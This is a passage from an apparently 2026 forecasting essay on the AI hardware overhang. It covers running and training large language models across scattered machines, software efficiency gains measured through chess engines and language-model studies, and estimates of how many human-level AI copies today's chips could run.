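Petals, a system that Borzunov and colleagues built, showed in 2022 and 2023 that volunteers could run a large model this way. It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on 14 servers in Europe and North America, including personal machines and servers from university labs. It generated 0.83 tokens per second for a single conversation. That was slow, but someone with a single GPU would otherwise have had to keep loading the weights from ordinary memory, which would have produced at most 0.18 tokens per second.

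The Petals tests can also be used to check the delay calculation. When Borzunov and colleagues raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, BLOOM took about 0.2 seconds longer per token with three servers and about 0.95 seconds longer with twelve. Both increases work out to 70 or 80 milliseconds per server, so assuming 50 is somewhat optimistic for machines this far apart.

More recent systems mostly improve the scheduling. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, on seven machines with gaming GPUs in separate data centers. Its throughput was up to 3.6 times that of an older system, though the average delay between machines was only 10 milliseconds. BloomBee ran the 30-billion-weight version of LLaMA on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. It produced 108 tokens per second across 32 conversations, compared with 89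 for Petals on the same hardware.

The largest model in these tests was Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Cascadia*, split it among eleven Intel PCs on a local network, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. A single conversation ran at 8 tokens per second with guessing. Repeated test prompts raised that figure, since the software learns phrases that have come up before. In a separate test, the rate was 5.7 tokens per second the first time through a set of prompts and 10.2 the second. With two to eight conversations at once, each ran at about 2.3 tokens per second.

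| System | Model size | Machines and network | Conversations | Tokens/s each | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | 176 billion | 14 servers, two continents | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BloomBee | 30 billion | 3 GPUs, US and Canada | 32 | 3.4 | 108 |
| BloomBee | 30 billion | 3 GPUs, links slowed to 20 megabits | 32 | 2.1 | 67 |
| Cascadia | 975 billion | 11 PCs, local network | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
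| Cascadia | 975 billion | 11 PCs, local network | 88 | 0.7 | 60 |

We estimate that Cascadia would generate about 1 token per second in each conversation if it ran over the internet. At 2.3 tokens per second, a token takes about 0.43 seconds, and eleven hops of 53 milliseconds would add 0.58 seconds. With 88 conversations, the total would fall from 60 to around 40 tokens per second. If the PCs were all in one city and a hop took 5 milliseconds, the network would add less than 0.1 seconds per token.

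Long texts were a more serious problem for Cascadia than the network. After reading a prompt of 64,000 tokens, the PCs took nearly two hours to produce the first new token. Berenbaum and colleagues traced the delay to one part of the program that used a single processor core on each machine, so better software should shorten it a lot.

### Machines that fail, lag or cheat

Home computers go offline without warning. If each of 25 machines does so once a day on average, the chain breaks about once an hour. Each machine holds its own part of the key-value cache, so when one goes offline, part of the model's record of the conversation is lost too.

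Petals handles this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it has sent to each machine. If a machine disappears, the user's computer sends the saved data to another with the same layers. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small version of BLOOM on four GPUs, making one transfer in a thousand fail. Writing 1,024 tokens takes about 4,000 transfers, so a program that started over after every failure almost never finished without interruption. That program's average speed fell from 15.5 tokens per second to 0.48, while the Petals method fell only from 10.7 to 7.8.

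Recovery still takes time when the text is long. For 100,000 tokens at 24 kilobytes each, the user's computer would have to upload 2.4 gigabytes, which takes over five minutes on a typical home connection. The system also needs spare machines that already hold the missing layers.

Unequal machines are easier to deal with. Parallax gives more layers to faster cards with more memory, and it measures delays every second or two to choose the best route for each request. BloomBee leaves out machines that would slow the chain down. It can also move the key-value caches into a computer's ordinary memory, which in one test let two GPUs do the work of three. On 20-megabit links, two GPUs were about 22% faster than three because the data made one less hop. A count of the world's home computers therefore overstates what they can contribute to a split model, since many would slow it down.

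A volunteer might also cheat, for example by running a less demanding model and collecting payment for the real one. Prime Intellect had to address this in 2025, when it invited the public to help run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with hundreds of billions of weights. Prime Intellect reports that more than 1,250 GPUs, ranging from gaming cards to data-center chips, joined in three days.

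Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a way to catch faulty machines. Each machine produces a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results, which a checker can compare with the correct computation. If the final answer to a problem is right, the system treats every machine in the group as honest. If the answer fails the check, the system checks the fingerprints machine by machine until it finds the first faulty one, then cuts that machine's reward. This suits mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. For work that can't be checked automatically, the system would have to inspect fingerprints even when nothing looked wrong.

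Privacy is harder to protect because the volunteers' machines process data from the user's text. Borzunov and colleagues list this among the limitations of Petals.

### Whole models that exchange text

A smaller model avoids most of these problems if it fits on one machine. BloomBee's 30-billion-weight LLaMA would need about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. A single RTX 4090 could hold it and run it at up to about 65 tokens per second, based on memory bandwidth. BloomBee gave each conversation roughly a twentieth of that speed using three GPUs across North America, though it stored the weights more precisely. Very small models run well even on a laptop chip. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) measured 60 to 127 tokens per second on Apple's M2 for several models with at most a few billion active weights.

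Whole models on separate machines can also work together by sending each other text. A report of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few milliseconds. If one model split across 25 machines wrote the same report, the machines would send each other about 6 gigabytes in total. A delay of 50 milliseconds also hardly matters to an agent that sends a message every few minutes. An earlier paper from *Cascadia*'s developers, also called *Cascadia* (2026), describes a scheduler that can use both whole copies on single machines and models split across several.

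Whether a thousand agents exchanging text count as one AI makes little difference to estimates of a hardware overhang, which depend on how many copies can work at once. It matters more if a task needs one mind to consider a lot of information at once, because agents that communicate only by text have to leave some of it out.

However, each location needs enough hardware to run a whole copy of the AI. Data centers have enough, so a human-level AI of K3's size could run at its normal speed in hundreds of them, with the copies cooperating over ordinary connections. Home computers could do the same only if someone made a human-level AI small enough to fit on one.

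Until then, home users would have to split the model, and the split model would be too slow to meet the definition of human-level AI used here. At 1 token per second, a job that takes a person an hour would take between 28 hours and 12 days if the model used as many tokens as GPT-5. Good guessing might make the model three times faster. It could still be useful for large batches of work that nobody needs soon, especially if the texts are short.

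This conclusion would be wrong if somebody ran a trillion-weight model over ordinary home connections at 30 tokens per second or more per conversation. The most likely ways to reach that speed are much better guessing and home computers with several times as much memory, which would mean fewer hops.

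## Training an AI across scattered machines

Training a model across scattered machines takes far more communication than running a finished one. In training, the weights change at every step, and all the machines have to keep working from nearly the same version of them. When the machines run a finished model, they pass small results to each other and the weights stay the same.

The standard method is data parallelism. Each machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of text, and works out how every weight should change to improve the predictions. This list of changes, called the gradient, is as long as the list of weights. The machines average their gradients, apply the average to their copies, and only then start the next batch. Without averaging, each copy would learn only from its own text, and the copies would gradually become different models.

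Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home connections for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million, takes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a machine has to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits at 60 megabits per second:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

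235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Adding machines wouldn't shorten this, because each one would still have to exchange a full gradient at every update.

Waiting is a problem even inside data centers. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) describes the networks in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest training clusters, and reports that the slowest messages largely determine the speed of very large runs. A single broken chip can also stop all the others. *Agora* notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

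### Sending less, and less often

The largest saving comes from DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each machine trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights:

change sent = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The machines average these changes and use the result to update the shared weights. Part of each update carries over into the next, a technique called momentum, which works much better than simply averaging the weights. In the original experiments, machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. For DeepSeek V3, that would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

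Coarser numbers help too. Sending each change in 4 bits instead of 32 would bring the ten years down to about 15 months.

Machines can also leave out most of the changes and send only the largest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the saving compared with sending everything at 32 bits was

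(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Combined with 500 local steps, this would reduce DeepSeek V3's 5,000 years to less than a month. That is only a calculation, though. Lidin and colleagues took only 30 local steps between exchanges, and Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques together or at large scale.

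The machines can keep training during the communication that remains. In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, they exchange fragments of the weights at different times, and an update that arrives a few steps late does little harm.

They still have to wait for the slowest machine at every exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes that wait. Groups of chips train at their own pace and send their weights in the background to a central program, which merges them as soon as enough groups have sent theirs. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so some chip fails every 13 seconds. A run in lockstep kept only 40% of the cluster doing useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the run into 16 independent groups raised this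 to 86%. The team's real training runs were about a thousand times smaller than the simulation.

### Splitting the model by layers

All these versions of DiLoCo require each participant to hold the whole model. DeepSeek V3's weights fill 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits each, and training needs much more memory than that, so a participant would have to be a small data center.

Pluralis Research, the company that built Agora, instead splits the model by layers, much as Petals does to run one. Training requires the machines to send results forward to make a prediction and backward to work out how the weights should change. In Pluralis's 8.6-billion-weight model, each handover involves sending 5,120 numbers per token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, that comes to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

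*Agora* reduces the data each machine sends about 100-fold by restricting the model itself. Every layer may only add results that about 51 numbers can describe, so a machine sends those 51 and the next machine reconstructs all 5,120 exactly. However, the restriction leaves the model with only 8.6 billion adjustable weights instead of about 12 billion.

Several machines hold copies of the same layers, and these copies have to be kept consistent. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5% of their weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

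Larger models make this kind of splitting easier. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the data a machine has to send but quadruples the arithmetic it does between messages, so a slow connection delays it less. The advantage shrinks if the model grows so much that it needs more machines in the chain.

### Machines that only generate attempts

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across scattered machines. After a model has learned from text, developers have it attempt problems many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Machines anywhere can generate the attempts and send back only text. Their copy of the model can be two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest weights.

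Prime Intellect used this arrangement in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, with the help of more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights, partly because the system had nothing to learn from problems on which all the attempts scored the same, and threw them out.

Sending the new weights to every machine can still be slow, because a model of that size takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes software that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on can be as small as a few megabytes, which a home connection can upload in about a second.

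These savings matter because reinforcement learning has become a large part of how developers train leading models. But the model must first learn from text, and each machine that generates attempts has to deal with all the memory problems of running the model. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

### Three training runs

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
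|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Machines at one time | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each | about 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis |
| Who could join | approved participants | anyone with the hardware | anyone with a suitable card and connection |

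Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then stopped for about 8 minutes to exchange updates, so they were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing to train. This suggests that training over the internet reduced quality only modestly.

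Covenant-72B is a much larger model, and its developers let strangers take part for a reward. A checking program tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on that participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helps catch people who copy others' work. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 at a time.

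The participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Communicating that quickly probably required faster connections than the paper assumes. Even after compression, each update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, and uploading that at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates, or nearly 40 gigabytes in a full round.

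Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, LLM360's K2 scored 65.5% and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, Llama 2 scored 84.3% and Covenant-72B scored 80.6%. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much training computation as Llama 2, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the models learned from different text, so better data could have made up for some loss from Covenant-72B's training method.

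Size alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that another group trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Pluralis-8B comes closest to training an AI on people's own computers. The training run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Contributors needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download connection, which rules out nearly all home computers. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

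For each unit of advertised computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Its predictions were slightly worse than those of a reference model that Pluralis trained in a data center. But the reference model had the same restricted layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction reduces quality. The reference model's training also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

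The run depended heavily on Pluralis. The company's own machines held the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30% of the pooled computing power, helped with every part in between, and did all the averaging. Pluralis therefore had machines holding every part of the model in this run, although *Agora* presents the system as one in which nobody ever has the complete weights.

The amount of computing was small too. At 40% of their peak speed, 22 H100s could have done the same work in 40 days, and they would fit in three servers.

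### The cost of adding machines

A larger network has more computing power but uses it less effectively. Between exchanges, each copy of the model adjusts to fit its own data. The more copies there are, the more of these adjustments cancel out when the system averages the copies.

Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run to reach the same quality. The true figure could be quite different, because this estimate extrapolates a long way from eight participants.

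Pluralis ran into a version of this problem with far fewer machines. The last part of its model was the slowest, and adding machines there would have sped up the whole chain. The company decided not to add them because the extra copies of that part would have drifted apart, slowing the learning more than the added speed would have helped it.

Batch size, the amount of text processed for each update to the model, sets another limit. More machines can process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, extra text hardly improves the update, so adding machines speeds up processing without speeding up learning much.

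Some differences between machines do little harm to training. In Pluralis's tests with a model of about a billion weights, training still worked with some machines doing a tenth as much work as others. Learning slowed noticeably only when fewer than about 85% of the machines' contributions were included in the average, and it recovered after the system removed the machines that kept failing.

### Can internet training catch up?

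The optimistic case goes back at least to *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024). Long, who works at Pluralis and so has an interest in the answer, argued that the technical obstacles were solvable and that networks of strangers could become larger than any company's cluster. He thought higher costs would matter little if the result was the best model, because most customers would switch to it. His main evidence was Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. By comparison, the 350,000 H100s that Meta was planning to buy when he wrote would use 0.24 gigawatts.

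The gap Long pointed to has since narrowed but not closed. By the end of 2025, all the world's AI data centers together, at roughly 18 gigawatts, matched the power Bitcoin's miners had used in 2022. The largest single site was still expanding toward a little over one gigawatt.

In December 2025, Epoch AI agreed that training a leading model over the internet was probably feasible, but doubted that anyone would collect enough hardware. The largest internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest centralized ones. They had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI didn't expect this to happen before 2030.

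Its reasons concern who would supply the hardware. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still be enough for a leading model today. But companies with that much money can build data centers, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to rent computers from strangers.

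The runs of 2026 support the pessimistic half of this forecast. Twentyfold growth would have produced a training run over the internet of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23, within the range that Epoch AI had already reported for 2025, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1. The largest centralized runs have probably passed 10^27 FLOP, which would make the gap about 2,000-fold. One slow year doesn't disprove a trend. An internet run of 10^25 FLOP or more in 2027 would be much better evidence that the gap can close.

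Gaming cards alone would have trouble closing the gap. The typical card in the earlier hardware count does 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At 24% of that speed, the average in the Pluralis run, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 24 million cards for 100 days. The central guess of 10^29 FLOP for a human-level AI would occupy 660 million cards for a year, more than three times as many as exist. Both figures leave out the quality lost by adding machines, and most of those cards have too little memory to join a run like Pluralis's.

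A better learning method could change this conclusion. If it could train a human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computation in one human childhood, a network only slightly larger than Covenant's could run the training over the internet.

### One company with many data centers

Companies that own several data centers can connect them with private fiber, which avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometers of fiber would link the sites, which together would use 10 gigawatts, far more than a utility could easily supply in one place.

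In 100 days, the sites could do about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, half the central guess for a human-level AI. Epoch AI imagines them training a model with 72 trillion weights. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, so the sites would need to exchange their gradients in less than a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. Sending the gradients in the remaining time would require a connection of 6 petabits per second, 100 million times as fast as a typical home upload.

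The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch, as the chips in one building do, so the model wouldn't lose quality from infrequent or compressed updates.

Companies have already done this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-weight model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, using roughly 3,000 GPUs, and reached more than 96% of its single-site speed, so the distance slowed training only slightly. Training across 23 sites might not work as well as training across two, because every additional link can fail.

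Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because one site is simpler to build and run. It thinks they will probably link distant sites once their training runs need more than about 10 gigawatts. Microsoft is already planning a network of large data centers in different regions that could train a model together.

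## How better software gets more out of old hardware

Programmers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, so a hardware overhang can grow even if nobody makes another chip. All the estimates so far treat software as fixed, so they leave out this growth.

### Chess on old computers

Chess offers the clearest measurements, because a program's strength can be expressed as a number and anyone can still run many of the old programs. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* works out how small a computer could have beaten him with software from about two decades later.

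He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that picks moves by searching through possible positions. To imitate slower computers, he cut the number of positions it could examine, then had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead scores about 64% on average. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's level, 2,850 points, at 68 million instructions per second, slightly fewer than the 70 million a 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run.

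Hippke revised the estimate in 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using speeds measured by running Stockfish on old processors. The new estimate was that a home computer running Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997 instead of 1994. The home-computer programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. Hippke had first estimated that better software reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

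The year is uncertain. By the 2021 figures, Stockfish must examine about 83,000 positions per move to play at a rating of 2,850. A 1995 Pentium would take about 13 seconds to do that, comfortably within tournament thinking time, so the correct year may be earlier than 1997. Hippke also warned that his speeds for older computers could be off by a factor of a few.

Reducing Stockfish's computing power weakens it more when it has less to begin with. Halving its search from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335. On machines much older than the 486, the gap between old and new programs shrinks, because no program plays well on a very slow computer.

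Neural networks adapted less well to old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around one, reached 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish needed only about half as much computing to reach the same score. With a larger network, Leela might not run on such a machine. Language models are far larger neural networks, so memory is likely to limit them on old hardware long before speed does.

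Hippke also tested old software on newer hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (2021), while a good home processor became only 8 times faster in those years. He credited software with 50% to 70% of the improvement in ratings, though he tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

In some other fields, better software has contributed at least as much as better hardware. In the production-planning benchmark mentioned earlier, which advisers described to the US president in 2010, software doubled the speed about once a year and hardware once every 18 months. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, tested programs that decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with new programs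 on 20-year-old computers, and found that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

These comparisons can overstate what new software would do for old machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano raised the possibility that programmers had partly been fitting their programs to faster hardware. Such improvements help less on old computers, and the same problem comes up with language models.

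### How fast language models improve

For language models, the usual measure is how much less training computation a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold saving per year, close to the lower of the two recent rates that Epoch AI considers possible, which are threefold and tenfold.

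Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment more like Hippke's. They trained small models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public training text from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12-fold saving in compute and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined saving was about 44-fold over six years.

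| Comparison | Years | Saving from software | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Predicting text (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Small language models (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |

An overhang depends on how much computation it takes to run a model, and that falls by less than training computation does when training methods improve. Suppose a new method needs a third of the training computation, and the saving comes equally from fewer weights and less text. The model then has 1/√3 as many weights, so running it takes about 58% as much computation. Developers can reduce this further by training a small model on far more text than the amount that would minimize training computation. Patel and Han say leading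 developers use up to 100 times that amount.

Prices suggest that the cost of running AI models has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder, so better software may explain only part of the decline. The steepest drops came in the last year of the data.

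A reasonable central guess is that the computing needed to run one copy of an AI at a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year, though anything from 1.5-fold to 10-fold is plausible.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some software improvements are much more effective in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Splitting a model into experts, as K3 does, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Someone who discovered the technique when runs were small but measured its benefit when they were large would attribute the full factor of 4 to software, although part of that gain required more hardware.

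Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3-fold saving

To measure how much the new methods help on fixed hardware, the company would have to train again with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the new methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5.

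That correction is minor over one year, but over five years the two rates would lead to totals that differ by a factor of four. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, and he wants companies to publish the real ones.

Patel and Han's low yearly rate could be partly due to scale, since GPT-3's training took 30,000 times as much computation as their largest runs. They argue that work on model design mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a test on small models would miss most of that benefit. Such a test may also overstate the gain from better text, because a small model has limited capacity and benefits from careful selection, while a large one can train on mediocre text without much harm. So their 3.7-fold gain from model design is probably too low for the largest models, and their 12-fold gain from better text is probably too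 high.

### OpenAI's loss data

The OpenAI results discussed earlier, from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), record the models' pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Cotra, Denain and their coauthor calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. Under the old trend, the loss fell by 0.022 per year, so the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year. Under the new trend of 0.156 per year, it rises by about 17% a year, though larger training runs could account for much of the change.

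In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a sudden burst of better software. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it acquired more chips than it was using well. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply the improvements and the extra chips all at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

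Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, would help distinguish catching up from a general acceleration. According to Techkoll's AI-written summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's explanation for a good part of the sevenfold change.

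The old trend may also look flatter than it was. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, with most of the gap due to reinforcement learning. However, a reasoning model like o3 writes far more tokens per answer, so a given set of chips can run fewer copies of it.

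The loss data are therefore a reason to take the upper part of the 1.5- to 10-fold range more seriously, but they don't justify multiplying the central rate by seven. The rate could still rise, since Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them.

### From the largest models to one gaming card

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If a human-level AI followed the same pattern, home computers with such a card would become part of the hardware overhang within about a year of its arrival.

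K3 has 58 times as many weights as a 24-gigabyte card can hold. The card fits 48 billion at half a byte each, with no memory left for the conversation. If the number of weights needed for K3's abilities fell threefold per year, a model with those abilities would fit on the card in 3.7 years. At 1.7-fold per year, it would take more than seven years, and even at tenfold it would take about 21 months.

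Epoch AI's lag may be so much shorter partly because it depends on benchmarks. Developers often tune small models to score well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI warned that the lag in ordinary use is probably longer.

Another reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. This can transfer a lot of skill with little compute, but developers have to build the large model first. The first human-level AI will have no human-level AI to learn from, so it may need far more hardware than later versions. Existing machines might therefore run a modest number of copies at first and many times more a year later.

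Stored knowledge is harder to shrink, because no software can fit more than 24 gigabytes of information in the card's memory, about a quarter of Byrnes's later guess for what a person knows. A small model can look up the rest, but only if it stores enough to search for the right things. Chess is poor evidence on this point, because stored knowledge helps a chess program so little. Hippke notes that 140 terabytes of solved endgames add only about 50 points to a program's rating.

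The supply of good text could also run short. Better text contributed more than better models did in Patel and Han's experiment, but developers can improve text only to a limited extent by filtering the internet. Text written by AI may make up for this, though Patel and Han didn't test it. If a human-level AI needs at least about 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of the brain-based estimates, threefold yearly savings starting from 10^15 would reach that limit in about four years.

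The best way to check these estimates would be to test small models on tasks their developers could not have tuned them for, such as the private office tasks that Hong used. If a model on one 24-gigabyte card matched K3 on such tasks by the end of 2027, the number of weights needed would have fallen about 15-fold per year, and the central guess of threefold would be much too low. If small models match K3 only on public benchmarks, home computers will take longer to become part of an overhang than the 2025 estimate implies.

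## How many copies the existing hardware could run

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated how many human-level AIs could run if they had every computer on Earth. She put the world's hardware at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. For the needs of one mind she used 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the published estimates for the brain:

2 × 10^20 ÷ 10^18 = 200 minds

The hardware total could have been several times higher, so she estimated that it could run about a hundred or a thousand copies. A company could have hired that many people for a few hundred million dollars a year. But published estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The same hardware could have run millions of copies at the lowest estimate and not even one at the highest.

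Grace mostly assumed that the world's hardware would grow by 25% a year, or ninefold in a decade. AI chips alone now provide about 200 times her 2016 total, though part of that increase comes from counting lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster. The table repeats her division for three estimates of the brain's computing power.

| FLOP/s per copy | All hardware, 2016 (2 × 10^20) | AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (2 × 10^22) | AI chips running in December 2026 (4 × 10^22) |
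|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 20 million | 40 million |
| 10^18 | 200 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Replacing her estimate for the brain with Carlsmith's 10^15 multiplies the number of copies by 1,000, a larger increase than ten years of chip production brought. The table also assumes that chips run at their peak speed. Applying the earlier discount for real chips lowers the count from 40 million copies to between 2 and 12 million.

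### The same division with a real model

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token supply makes it possible to do this with a model that exists. It covers Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active weights, on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Their combined peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so if arithmetic were the only limit, they could write

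4.2 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 32 × 10^9) ≈ 660 billion tokens per second

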